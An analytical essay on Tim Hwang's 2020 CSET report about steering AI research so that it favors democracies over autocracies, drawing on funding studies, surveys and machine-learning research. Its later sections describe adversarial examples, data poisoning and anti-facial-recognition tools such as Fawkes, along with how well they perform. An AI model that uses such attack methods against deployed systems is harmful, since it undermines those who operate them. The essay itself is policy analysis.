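# Tim Hwang's "Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition": steering AI research to favor democracies

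## What the report argues

In June 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University, published Tim Hwang's *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition*. Hwang asks how democracies can compete with authoritarian states in artificial intelligence without giving up privacy and public consent. He proposes a "terrain strategy," in which democratic governments steer AI research so that the technology itself comes to suit them better. They would do this by funding lines of research that would remove a handicap of democracies or undermine an advantage of autocracies.

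The autocracy the report discusses is mainly China. In July 2017 the Chinese government issued a national plan to make the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030, and Chinese cities pledged billions of dollars to AI development. By October 2018 China had 14 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion each. American commentators wrote of an arms race, and in 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to look for ways to keep the American lead.

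Hwang takes up the worry that an authoritarian form of government may itself be an advantage in AI. Such an advantage would be structural, meaning that it comes from how a state governs rather than from its budget or the skill of its engineers. It would be harder to counter than a rival's spending, which a country can answer by spending more.

### Four inputs and three advantages

Hwang's argument starts with how machine learning works. This branch of AI, in which computer systems improve by processing data, is behind the field's most dramatic recent advances. To build a cat detector, engineers run a learning algorithm on many photographs that people have labelled "cat". After many calculations, this produces a model, a piece of code that can pick out cats in new photographs. Hwang identifies four inputs in this example: training data, learning algorithms, compute (the computing power that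 runs the calculations) and talent (the people who set up the system and judge the result). In most applications, a developer who lacks one of the four ends up with a poor model or none.

The inputs can also be used to predict roughly who will do well. Suppose several firms want to sell cat detectors. A firm that runs an online community for cat lovers already has the pictures, while its competitors must buy them or send out photographers. A newcomer with no pictures but an experienced machine-learning team might still beat an established cat-photo business that cannot recruit specialists. Hwang then asks the same question about governments and finds three reasons to think that authoritarian ones have an advantage.

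Autocracies may collect training data more easily. Many already gather it through surveillance, and they may have no strong privacy laws to stop them from collecting more or ordering companies to hand over theirs. In democracies, private companies with legal protections often hold the large datasets. This "data advantage" is easier access to data when a project needs it. Hwang does not say that autocracies hold more data in total, and he notes that Google and Facebook have enormous amounts.

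Authoritarian states can also impose a system on the public without its consent. The technology then comes into use sooner and generates more data that engineers can use to improve it. In a democracy, citizens can sue or protest, journalists can turn opinion against a project, and engineers can refuse to work on it.

Authoritarian governments also have a stronger motive to fund AI. AI promises to help with what Hwang calls social control, which covers surveillance, censorship and the suppression of dissent. Because such control bears on a regime's survival, the spending is easy to justify. A democracy has no such urgent need and has to weigh AI against everything else it might fund.

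Data is the only one of the four inputs that appears directly on this list. Hwang does not claim that authoritarian states have a built-in advantage in algorithms, compute or talent, except that a more motivated state will spend more on them. His argument therefore depends a good deal on whether data is the input that limits developers.

Hwang's main example is facial recognition. SenseTime, a Chinese company that builds facial recognition models, worked with the Chinese government on surveillance, which gave it a large supply of face data and let it test its products at scale without public consent. American developers met resistance. Academic researchers documented racial and gender bias in commercial systems, journalists exposed how some startups had obtained their photographs, and several cities banned the technology after lobbying by civil society groups. Google supported a moratorium,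 and Congress was considering a law that would require consent to collect or share face data. Hwang expected Chinese companies to keep leading the field for the foreseeable future.

Facial recognition is a good example, but a favorable one, because the state buys the technology, supplies the data and owns the test site, so all three advantages apply at once. They may not all apply in translation or drug discovery, where a police force has little to contribute.

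Hwang qualifies the claim in other ways. Inputs alone do not determine success, since a company with an inferior detector may be better at marketing. Success also depends heavily on how well an organization fits a new tool into its existing work. Some Chinese projects for surveillance and social control had turned out far less effective than commentators supposed. Citizens under authoritarian rule find ways to avoid monitoring, and bureaucratic infighting can keep a government from using good technology well. Hwang therefore claims only that autocracies have an edge in building and deploying AI, all else being equal.

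### Why steer research at all

By 2020, American strategists had already proposed larger research budgets, tax breaks, easier government funding for companies outside the defense industry, and recruitment of talent from abroad. Some also wanted to make more data available. Hwang calls such proposals "laudable" but objects that they don't distinguish between kinds of AI. If current AI favors autocracies, a general increase in funding would produce more technology that favors them. Much of the money would also go to work that companies were doing anyway.

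A democracy could try to match its rivals' access to data by weakening its own privacy rules. Hwang thought the United States had begun to do so, citing a February 2019 executive order that lowered barriers to citizens' data. The terrain strategy is meant to let democracies compete without weakening privacy protections.

Steering AI research to favor democracies can work only if the technology is open to change. Hwang argues that machine learning is a family of distinct techniques, whose makeup had shifted a good deal over the previous decade. For example, few-shot learning, in which a system performs a new task after seeing only a few examples, had grown into an active subfield. So had research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misread them. Progress on a problem depends partly on how many researchers decide to work on it, so anyone who can influence those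 decisions can influence what the technology becomes.

This reasoning has a gap. The growth of the two subfields is evidence that machine learning changes, but not that governments caused the change or could have steered it in a different direction.

Hwang borrows a rule for what government should fund from Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* inspired the creation of the National Science Foundation. Bush held that government should support "areas of science in which the public interest is acute" but which private sources would not support enough. Hwang applies this rule to AI, making the state a "gap filler" that looks at where companies are already advancing the field and funds the useful work they neglect.

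Hwang proposes three research targets, one to counter each authoritarian advantage. He would counter easier data collection by funding methods that need less real-world data, which would make easy access to data less of an advantage. These methods include few-shot learning; simulation learning, which trains a model in a virtual environment; and self-play, in which a system generates its own data by competing with itself.

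Hwang argues that democracies can counter authoritarian governments' power to impose AI by developing AI that their own publics would accept willingly. This requires research on interpretability (how and why a model produces its outputs), fairness, and ways to train models without exposing personal information. Democracies would still need public consent, but they would get it faster and more often.

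Hwang's answer to the stronger motive is more aggressive. He wants democracies to help people defeat AI surveillance and censorship, for instance by turning research on adversarial examples into free clothing patterns that confuse recognition systems. If surveillance and censorship systems become unreliable, a regime has less reason to pay for them. At the least, it would have to divert money to defending them.

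The gap-filler rule fits the first of these targets best. Large companies invest in AI partly because it exploits the huge datasets they already own, so they have little reason to prioritize methods that need less data. The rule fits the other targets less well. Hwang acknowledges that companies were already funding work on interpretability and fairness, and that research on attacks against AI systems may not be seriously underfunded. There, the government would only need to coordinate scattered work and turn laboratory findings into tools that ordinary people can use.

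### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. The advantages exist: authoritarian states do find it easier to get data, to impose AI systems and to justify the expense.
2. Funding can change the direction of research.
3. Private firms underinvest in the areas that Hwang picks out.
4. The results help democracies more than their rivals, even when researchers publish them openly.

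The fourth premise is easy to miss. A Chinese laboratory can read a paper on few-shot learning as readily as an American one, so the reasoning must be that methods that need less data most help those who have trouble getting it, and that autocracies gain little from interpretability because they never needed consent. Whether premises 1, 3 and 4 hold depends on the research target. Premise 2 is the same for every target, and economists have tested it directly, though in other sciences.

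### How far money moves scientists

Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much it costs to make a scientist change topic. His data come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Applicants normally propose their own topics, but the agency also issues "requests for applications", which reserve money for a topic it chooses. NIH staff told Myers that they use these requests to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants. Hwang wants governments to do something similar in AI.

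Myers took roughly 140,000 scientists who might have applied and paired them with the calls, which made 20.2 million pairs. For each pair he scored how closely the scientist's earlier papers resembled the call, using an algorithm that looks for shared topics and gives more weight to rare ones. He then estimated how the chance of applying rose with this similarity and with the money on offer, while allowing for the number of competitors a scientist would expect to face. The ratio of the two effects gives the exchange rate between money and topic:

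*change of topic per extra dollar = effect of money on applying ÷ effect of similarity on applying*

Redirecting scientists through funding is expensive. To move a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity, the NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding. The abstract of an early draft, which appears in the 2018 Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science*, puts the cost at an extra $1 million a year.

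One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For her, one standard deviation is about the difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and moving on to a vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus in monkeys. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), having past work in the top percentile of similarity to a call has roughly 100 times the effect of having past work at the 80th percentile.

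Myers also reports, however, that the scientists who pursue targeted grants seem to be more productive, perhaps by enough to more than cover the extra cost. So targeted calls may be good value, even though they work largely by finding scientists whose work was already close to the topic.

Scientists who move to a new subject may not stay there. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) matched 10,475 British grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience, and compared those whose funder had set the aims with those who had set their own. The first group shifted their interests more, but both groups tended to return to their old subjects when the funding ended.

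Swedish evidence fits less well with the idea that the grant itself redirects research. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, found that applicants to targeted calls moved toward the topic more than similar scientists who did not apply, but winners moved no faster than rejected applicants. Perhaps writing a proposal is enough to interest someone in the topic, or perhaps applicants were already heading that way; the study cannot fully separate the two. Younger researchers do not seem easier to redirect either. The working-paper version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), which covers 21 calls between 2011 and 2018, found the lack of movement especially striking among junior grant winners. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a comparison of Norwegian and Swiss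 grants from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), also found no clear evidence that targeted money shifts topics more than open money does.

None of these studies is about machine learning specifically, and changing research topics could be easier in that field. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, whereas a machine-learning researcher can use the same computers and free software for different problems. But governments are one source of AI funding among many, and a researcher who dislikes the topic of a call for proposals may be able to find a company that will pay for something else.

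Premise 2 probably holds, then, but in a weaker form than the word "steer" suggests. A government can enlarge a line of research, at least while it keeps paying, and will get the most for its money from people who already work on it. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) also supports funding those people, because targeted funding that pulls researchers into unfamiliar areas may lead to less influential work. Hwang's targets are fairly well suited to this approach, since few-shot learning and interpretability both had active researchers in 2020, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was already funding programs in each. The strategy would have had to expand those programs and keep them going for years, which is considerably more feasible than redirecting a field.

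## Reducing the need for data

Hwang first proposes reducing AI's need for data. He wants governments to fund few-shot learning, simulation learning and self-play, which reduce that need in quite different ways.

### How the methods work

Transfer learning is a common route to few-shot learning. The system first learns a related task for which examples are plentiful. *Small Data's Big AI Potential* (Chahal, Toner and Rahkovsky, 2021) illustrates this with an app that identifies rare birds. The developer has only a few labelled photographs of each species, so she first trains a model on ImageNet, a database of millions of labelled pictures of all kinds. Once the model can distinguish sparrows from swallows, it needs far fewer photographs to learn the rare species.

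Simulation learning still uses a lot of data, but a computer generates it. Hwang's example is a robot arm learning to pick things up. Engineers could have a bank of real arms grab at objects over and over and record which attempts succeed, but the arms are expensive to buy and maintain. Instead, they can build a virtual arm and virtual objects, run the attempts in software, and use the resulting model to control a real arm. The virtual arm can make many more attempts than a warehouse full of real arms could.

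Hwang illustrates self-play with two programs from DeepMind, Google's AI research lab. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, on 30 million moves from human games, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in late 2017, used no human moves. It played against itself repeatedly and learned from the results which moves tended to win. It reached champion level in chess, shogi, and Go.

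### Narrow parity and the cost in compute

Hwang predicted a "narrow parity", in which these methods would let democracies offset the authoritarian data advantage only in applications where the methods work. A drone trained in a simulator without wind, for example, may fly badly on a windy day. Engineers understand the physics of grasping well enough to simulate it, but nobody has a comparable model of human emotions or group behavior. This is a problem for the strategy because human behavior is also what a surveillance state records most.

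Data-saving methods also tend to need more compute. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Hwang described simulation and self-play as ways to substitute compute for data. For instance, a newcomer to agricultural robots might have no historical data on farm machinery, but with enough computers it could compete by simulating the machinery. Hwang thought the likely winners were companies such as Google and Facebook, which already had the computers. He was less sure about few-shot and transfer learning, which he thought might reduce the need for compute. In the 2020 report, he drops this distinction and treats higher compute use as a common feature of data-saving methods.

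Needing less data but more computing power looked like a good trade for the United States, since China's 2017 AI plan named a lack of high-end chips as a weakness. But this trade fits poorly with Hwang's claim that companies would neglect data-saving research. If simulation and self-play let a company with many computers enter markets where it has no data, that company has a good reason to pay for them, and Hwang's own example, AlphaZero, came from Google.

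### When saving data helps the side with less

Autocracies can read published research too, so a method that saves data for everyone may not change who is ahead. A toy formula, made up here for illustration and not taken from Hwang, shows when it would:

*error = D^(−b)*

D is the number of training examples, and b is how quickly the error falls as D grows. If b is 0.3, a side with 1,000 examples has an error of about 0.126 and a side with 10,000 has an error of about 0.063, so the side with more data makes about half as many mistakes.

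If someone publishes a method that makes each example as useful as ten, the side with 1,000 examples performs as if it had 10,000, and the side with 10,000 as if it had 100,000. Both error rates halve, to about 0.063 and 0.032, so the side with more data still makes half as many mistakes as the other.

A method that lowers b makes extra data matter less, which shrinks the relative edge of the side with more data. At b = 0.1, that side's error is 79% of the other side's instead of 50%. In this formula, lowering b alone would raise both sides' errors, so a useful method would also have to reduce the error that developers get from a small dataset. At the extreme, where simulation or self-play works, nobody needs collected data and having more of it doesn't help.

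An advantage in data can also stop mattering once both sides' systems are good enough. Suppose a system is useful only if its error is below 0.07. Before the new method, only the side with more data can build a useful system. Afterwards both can, and the lower error that extra data still brings may matter little.

The terrain strategy can therefore work even if the research is published openly, but not every data-saving method serves it. A funding agency that followed Hwang would need to look for methods that make extra data less useful, or for applications with a clear "good enough" level of performance. Hwang does not distinguish these cases from methods that reduce everyone's need for data but leave the gap unchanged.

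### Is the data advantage real?

The strategy also depends on China having a data advantage, which many people in 2020 thought it had. War on the Rocks' *The United States Can Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (2020) described a fear that data now mattered more than America's elite researchers and fast computers. According to the commentary, Chinese AI experts believed that a large population and lax privacy controls gave their country a durable advantage.

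CSET took a more skeptical view in *Messier than Oil*, a study of military AI published in July 2020, a month after Hwang's report. The title is a reply to the slogan that data is the new oil. Data is useful only for particular applications, so it makes little sense to compare countries' total data. The advantage in each application goes to the country that first has the relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. CSET doubted that China's access to commercial data would help its armed forces much. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would learn nothing about crossing a shelled landscape from civilian traffic data. *Messier than Oil* also suggested that newer methods might make large real-world datasets less important, though it was unclear whether they would suit military needs.

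These findings do not refute Hwang, because a state that can demand the right data for each project still has the easier access he had in mind. But they shift attention from collecting data to preparing it, and an autocracy has no obvious advantage in cleaning and labelling.

The best evidence that the data advantage exists comes from facial recognition, the industry Hwang used as his main example. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether Chinese facial recognition companies develop more commercial products after gaining access to government surveillance data. They identified 7,837 such companies and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They also collected the companies' software registrations and used a machine-learning model to sort the products by intended customer.

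A simple before-and-after comparison would not have been enough, because a police contract also brings money, reputation and political connections. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared companies that had all won police contracts, but in places with different numbers of cameras. They called a contract "data-rich" if the prefecture (a Chinese administrative area below the province) had more high-resolution surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. The effect of data is then:

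*effect of data = change in output after a data-rich contract − change in output after a data-scarce contract*

Adjusted for the industry's general growth, a company had released about 5.8 more commercial products three years after a data-scarce contract than before it, and about 7.7 more after a data-rich one. The difference of 1.9 products is 20.2% of what these companies had produced before their contracts. The companies with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 51.9%, so government work did not crowd out commercial work.

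Companies that win data-rich contracts are older and better funded, which could explain the result even if the data made no difference. But the two groups' output did not diverge before the contracts. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the companies' earlier productivity, left out Beijing and Shanghai, or counted only major software releases. To test whether reputation explained the result, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary, and still found a significant effect.

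The study has limits as a test of Hwang's claim. The economists could not observe the data that companies received, so they used the number of cameras as a stand-in. A count of products does not show how accurate the products are. The increase after a data-scarce police contract was about three-quarters as large as the increase after a data-rich one, so plentiful data accounts for only part of the increase. The study shows that government data helps companies, but because every company in the sample is Chinese, it does not show that an autocracy's companies outperform a democracy's.

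The title of Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* makes a stronger claim than the economists' paper, which leaves open how forms of government compare. Democracies also have government data. The paper mentions a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon for AI medical services, which would require access to nonpublic health data. Yang told Harvard Magazine that Western countries might treat access to government data as infrastructure, like roads, while keeping basic privacy protections.

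This study does not really conflict with *Messier than Oil*. Police data helped companies build products for shops because recognizing a face in a shop is much the same task as recognizing one in the street. The data advantage Hwang describes therefore looks real in facial recognition, and probably in other fields where a state already monitors what a developer wants to model, but it is a weak guide to AI as a whole.

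### Did companies neglect the research?

Chahal and colleagues incidentally tested Hwang's claim that companies neglect data-saving research. They studied what they call "small data" methods by identifying 150 research clusters, or groups of papers that cite one another, containing 80,324 papers from 2010 to 2020. They sorted the clusters into transfer learning (including few-shot learning), data labelling, artificial data, Bayesian methods (which build existing knowledge of a problem into a model) and reinforcement learning (which works by trial and error).

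American companies funded a larger share of small-data research than of AI research overall, and the US government funded a smaller share. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from Hwang's argument. Worldwide, however, governments funded a larger share of small-data research than of AI research overall.

The evidence is not strong. Chahal and colleagues had funding information for only about 20–30% of the papers. Nearly three-quarters of the papers were in Bayesian methods and reinforcement learning, and only a tenth were in transfer learning. Some of the Bayesian work may use large datasets. A share of papers is also weak evidence of whether the funding was enough, which is the test under the gap-filler rule. Still, Hwang doesn't offer enough evidence to show that American companies were ignoring this research.

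Chahal and colleagues tentatively suggested that the US government put more money into transfer learning, the fastest-growing of the five fields. Hwang would presumably have agreed. But China already published more papers on transfer learning than the United States did, and CSET forecast that its lead would grow. American papers received more citations in every category, after adjusting for their age. Both countries were therefore strong in transfer learning, and American funding would have gone to a field that Chinese researchers were also advancing.

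### Few-shot learning from more data

The largest advance in few-shot learning came just before Hwang's report, and it depended on an enormous amount of training data. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model it had trained on hundreds of billions of words. A user could type in a few examples of a new task, such as translating a phrase, and GPT-3 would often do the task correctly with no further training.

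Language models made data less of an obstacle for someone with a particular task, as Hwang had hoped, and more of one for anyone who wanted to build such a model. But much of the training text came from the public web and from books, and a government gets no special access to those by filming its streets. Language models therefore weakened the authoritarian data advantage in a way Hwang had not planned for, and without a government program to steer research toward that result.

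Chinese groups then became leading contributors to methods that need little human-made data. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek taught a language model to reason without showing it human-written reasoning. DeepSeek gave the model questions in mathematics, coding and logic, and had it produce 16 answers to each. A program checked whether each answer was right and gave it a reward, r. The training method then scored every answer against the rest of its group:

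*score = (r − average r in the group) ÷ standard deviation of r in the group*

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Over many rounds, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American high school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

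*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Pennsylvania State University, removed the human-written questions as well. One model both invented programming problems and solved them, and a computer ran the programs to check the answers. To keep the problems at a useful difficulty, training rewarded the model only for inventing problems it solved some of the time, with a reward of 1 minus its success rate. The best 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 1.8 points higher across coding and mathematics tests than the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems.

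This is self-play much as Hwang described it, and both of the limits he identified still apply. The methods need a reliable way to check answers, which exists for mathematics and code but not for tasks such as writing well. *DeepSeek-R1* lists hard questions, a reliable checker and sufficient compute as the keys to the method. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models improved more, by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

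"Zero data" is also an overstatement, because Zhao and colleagues began with Qwen, a language model developed in China that had already learned from a large body of text. DeepSeek's starting model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it did not include them on purpose.

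Distillation reduces the need for data in a way that Hwang did not consider. A developer asks a stronger model questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Distillation mainly helps whoever is behind, which in language models has been China.

This does not mean Hwang's first target was a mistake. He wanted parity in access to data, and a model that learns from checkable mathematics problems does not need surveillance footage. But the research did not need support from democratic governments to avoid neglect, and it has not favored democracies over China. It has made other inputs, above all compute, more important.

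### Robots

Collected data may now matter most in robotics. Developers could train language models on decades of public text, but there is no similar store of recordings of robots handling objects. Simulation supplies some of the missing data, but soft cloth and sticky drawers are hard to simulate, as wind is in Hwang's example.

The Chinese state is trying to supply the rest. The University of Virginia's *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025) describes how the government has declared data a national strategic resource and set up a National Data Bureau to oversee it. Several Chinese cities have backed centers where workers guide humanoid robots through chores such as folding clothes and record the movements for training.

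This could give Chinese robot makers a lead in data, but it would not be a structural advantage in Hwang's sense. Paying people to fold shirts by remote control requires money and patience but not weak privacy laws or a police state, so a democracy could open the same kind of center. The form of government would matter more if Beijing ordered factories to install robots and share the data they recorded, because a democracy would find that much harder to copy.

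## Winning public consent and weakening social control

The second advantage Hwang sees in autocracies is the power to impose AI without asking the public. Beijing, for example, could order factories to install robots. Hwang wants democracies to respond with research that improves AI's "democratic viability", meaning its ability to win public consent.

Hwang thinks democratic publics have good reasons to refuse much of today's AI, and he illustrates one of them, its opacity, with predictive policing. Police use software to forecast where crimes will happen and send patrols there. Residents of a heavily patrolled street will want to know why the software flagged it. If nobody can trace how the model reached its forecast, the police can't explain it, auditors struggle to find errors, and engineers struggle to fix them. The system also remains open to accusations of bias, whether or not it is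 biased.

Such accusations are sometimes correct. Amazon discovered that a model it used to sort job applications marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The model had learned from past hiring records, which were mostly of men. Similarly, a crime model trained on arrest records could overestimate crime in districts where police had made more arrests simply because they patrolled there more.

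Privacy is another reason to refuse. Developers usually gather training data in one place, and whoever holds it may later use it in ways the people it describes never agreed to.

### What the remedies do

Interpretability researchers try to describe a model's inner workings in terms a non-expert can use. In the policing example, their work might show that a forecast was based on recent burglaries, or on a factor that police chiefs would not defend in public. Hwang notes that making a model easier to explain sometimes makes it less accurate.

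Fairness researchers turn a definition of fairness into a mathematical rule and build models that follow it, but reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose that 50 of 100 loan applicants from one group would repay, and 20 of 100 from another. A lender who predicted repayment perfectly would make no mistakes about either group, but would approve 50% of the first and 20% of the second. To equalize the approval rates, the lender would have to refuse some applicants who would repay or approve some who wouldn't. Researchers can build a model that minimizes mistakes or one that equalizes approval rates, but someone with political authority has to choose between them.

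Hwang describes several ways to protect privacy, including homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A company could train a model on hospital records it cannot read, although this takes far more computing power than training on unencrypted data.

Federated learning leaves the data where it is. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's data and sends back only the resulting changes, which a central server combines. Those changes can still reveal something about the owner, so developers can add differential privacy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of attacks on training data, describes this as learning without relying heavily on any individual example or memorizing it. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training. The formal guarantee is:

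*chance of a result with your data ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without it*

The rule must hold for every possible result, and it must still hold when "with" and "without" are swapped. The number ε sets how strict the rule is. At ε = 0.1, including your data can raise the chance of any result by at most about 10.5%, so an outsider who sees the model learns very little about you. At ε = 2, including your data can make a result up to 7.4 times as likely. A smaller ε requires more noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

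Companies have their own reasons to fund interpretability. Doctors, for instance, hesitated to rely on unexplained warnings of kidney failure, so developers looked for ways to explain them. The AI company Anthropic now has an interpretability team.

Companies that sell AI to hospitals have to satisfy doctors, so they have a reason to explain what their systems do. They have less reason to build explanations for people who are affected by AI but don't buy it, such as a resident who wants to know why patrols keep coming down her street. If governments still have a gap to fill in interpretability, it is probably in explanations for these people.

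### Why publics distrust AI

Surveys confirm that the public in many democracies is wary of AI. For *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), the communications firm Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025. It asked whether they trusted AI and whether they embraced or rejected its growing use.

| Country | Trust AI | Embrace its growing use | Reject its growing use |
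|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 54% | 10% |
| Brazil | 67% | 35% | 24% |
| Germany | 39% | 16% | 42% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| United States | 32% | 17% | 49% |

National income may explain much of what looks like a large authoritarian advantage in public trust in AI. Brazil is a democracy, and its public is also fairly trusting. Reuters' *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025) reports that a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries found more trust in AI in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists India, another democracy, alongside China and Saudi Arabia among the surveyed countries where trust in AI at work was highest. Online surveys overrepresent young, urban and educated people in poorer countries, but the differences between countries remained after the researchers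 controlled for age and education.

Chinese trust in AI is qualified. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026*, 79% of Chinese respondents said that they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway. Among the Chinese respondents who told Edelman that they trust AI, 85% agreed that generative AI was being forced on them whether they wanted it or not, compared with 48% of their counterparts in the United States. So Hwang may be right that China imposes the technology, but this does not seem to have produced the hostility one would expect in a democracy. Edelman did not ask Chinese respondents whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI, so the poll cannot show how far confidence in the state explains these answers.

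Hwang's strategy depends more on whether opacity, bias and loss of privacy cause the distrust in democracies. Loss of privacy probably contributes to it. Among Americans who use AI less than once a month, 70% gave reasons that Edelman groups as "trust issues", which include worries about how their data is used and protected. Across the five countries, people who considered themselves informed about AI were more likely to be enthusiastic about it.

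That is encouraging for interpretability, but it doesn't show that explanations win people over. People who are already enthusiastic about AI may read more about it. Unlike Edelman's poll, an experiment could test this by explaining a system's decisions to some people and not to others, then comparing how many in each group accepted the system.

Much of the unease concerns matters that Hwang's remedies would not address. Knowing how a model works will not do much to reassure a worker who fears dismissal. Majorities of employees in all five countries said they would be more enthusiastic if they were sure their employer was using AI to raise productivity and not to eliminate jobs. Among Americans in the poorest quarter by income, 65% expected generative AI to leave people like them behind, as did 47% of those in the richest quarter.

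Technical guarantees also depend on public trust in whoever checks them. Few citizens can check the value of ε in a government database, so they have to rely on a regulator. But in an Ipsos survey reported by Stanford HAI, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore. Hwang accepts that democracies will need governance reforms as well as better technology. Based on these figures, the reforms may be harder to achieve, at least in the United States.

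### Would world markets reward democratic AI?

Hwang also argues that if people everywhere learn that AI can be transparent and protect privacy, they may start to demand these features as standard. Companies in democracies would have a head start in providing them, and foreign rivals would have to either spend money to catch up or stay out of the market. Even buyers with little commitment to democracy might prefer a transparent system, because it is easier to monitor.

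There is some demand of this kind. In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 79% of respondents agreed that products using AI should have to disclose it, although disclosure falls far short of explaining how the AI works. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Clear majorities in 11 of them thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but people did not place the most trust in the country they considered most capable.

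However, buyers do not always act on distrust, and the buyer is not always the person whose privacy is at stake. Some governments want to buy the kind of surveillance systems Hwang hopes the market will reject. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that semi-democratic and democratic governments, including those of Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka, have shown interest in facial recognition and "safe city" systems of the sort China exports. Working for the police at home also seems to help Chinese companies export. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that facial recognition companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in a place that had recently seen unrest.

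Hwang's trade argument is more plausible for products that people choose themselves, such as a chatbot or a medical app, than for systems that officials choose for them. Even in consumer products, the advantage could be temporary, because a Chinese company can adopt a published privacy method if its customers ask for one.

### Making surveillance unreliable

Third, Hwang aims to weaken authoritarian regimes' motive to invest in AI. He reasons that if citizens can fool cameras and censorship filters, a regime will value these tools less and put less money into AI, which will make it easier for democracies to keep up. He does not expect regimes to stop investing, because AI also promises economic gains.

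The weaknesses Hwang has in mind are real. Adversarial examples contain changes that people would not notice but that can cause a model to make mistakes. In one well-known case, a vision system classified a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the examples from which a model learns. Hwang imagines cameras that miss a wanted dissident or flag a loyalist by mistake, and filters that let banned news through.

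Hwang sees two jobs for democratic governments. The first is to publicize how these systems fail. If police forces hear about the failures often enough, they may stop believing the companies that sell the systems and keep their older, costlier methods. The second is to turn laboratory findings into products ordinary people can use, such as clothing that confuses cameras or software that spreads false data about its user. Researchers and consumer technology companies have little incentive to make such products.

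Hwang concedes that basic research in this area is already well funded and that the same technique might defeat both a system used to find dissidents and one used to detect cancerous cells. He proposes distributing only tools aimed at social control. This would help, because a shirt patterned to fool cameras wouldn't interfere with a hospital scanner. But the shirt might also hide a burglar from a shop camera in a democracy, and it can't be designed to work only for people with good intentions.

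His second and third targets also conflict in one respect. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* points out that differential privacy gives some protection against data poisoning, because a few altered training examples can have only a limited effect on the model. A regime could therefore stop a small group of activists from corrupting its models by using a privacy method that democracies had funded.

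### Can a regime repair its systems?

Hwang wrote that authoritarian regimes could not "patch" their systems against adversarial examples. He cited a survey that found that it is hard to prove any particular defense would work. This doesn't establish his conclusion, because a police force doesn't need that proof if its system works most of the time. Hwang also predicted that attackers and defenders would keep competing, which implies that some patches work.

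*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested two tools that resemble Hwang's proposal. Fawkes, which had more than 500,000 downloads, and LowKey make faint changes to a person's photographs before they are posted online. If a company trains a facial recognition model on the changed photographs, the model is supposed to misidentify that person in unaltered pictures.

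The researchers used more than 50,000 images of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, they treated a different celebrity as the user and used the tools to protect all of that person's training photographs. An ordinary model misidentified protected users 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected ones. But when the researchers trained a model on examples of the tools' output, its error rate was no higher for protected users than for anyone else.

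A company could defeat the tools without knowing about them. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and it could not fool a new recognition model that was available by March 2021. Updating Fawkes did not protect people who had relied on the old version. The update completely defeated one model when a user had applied it to every photograph, but when half of the photographs had the older protection, the model was wrong only 6% of the time.

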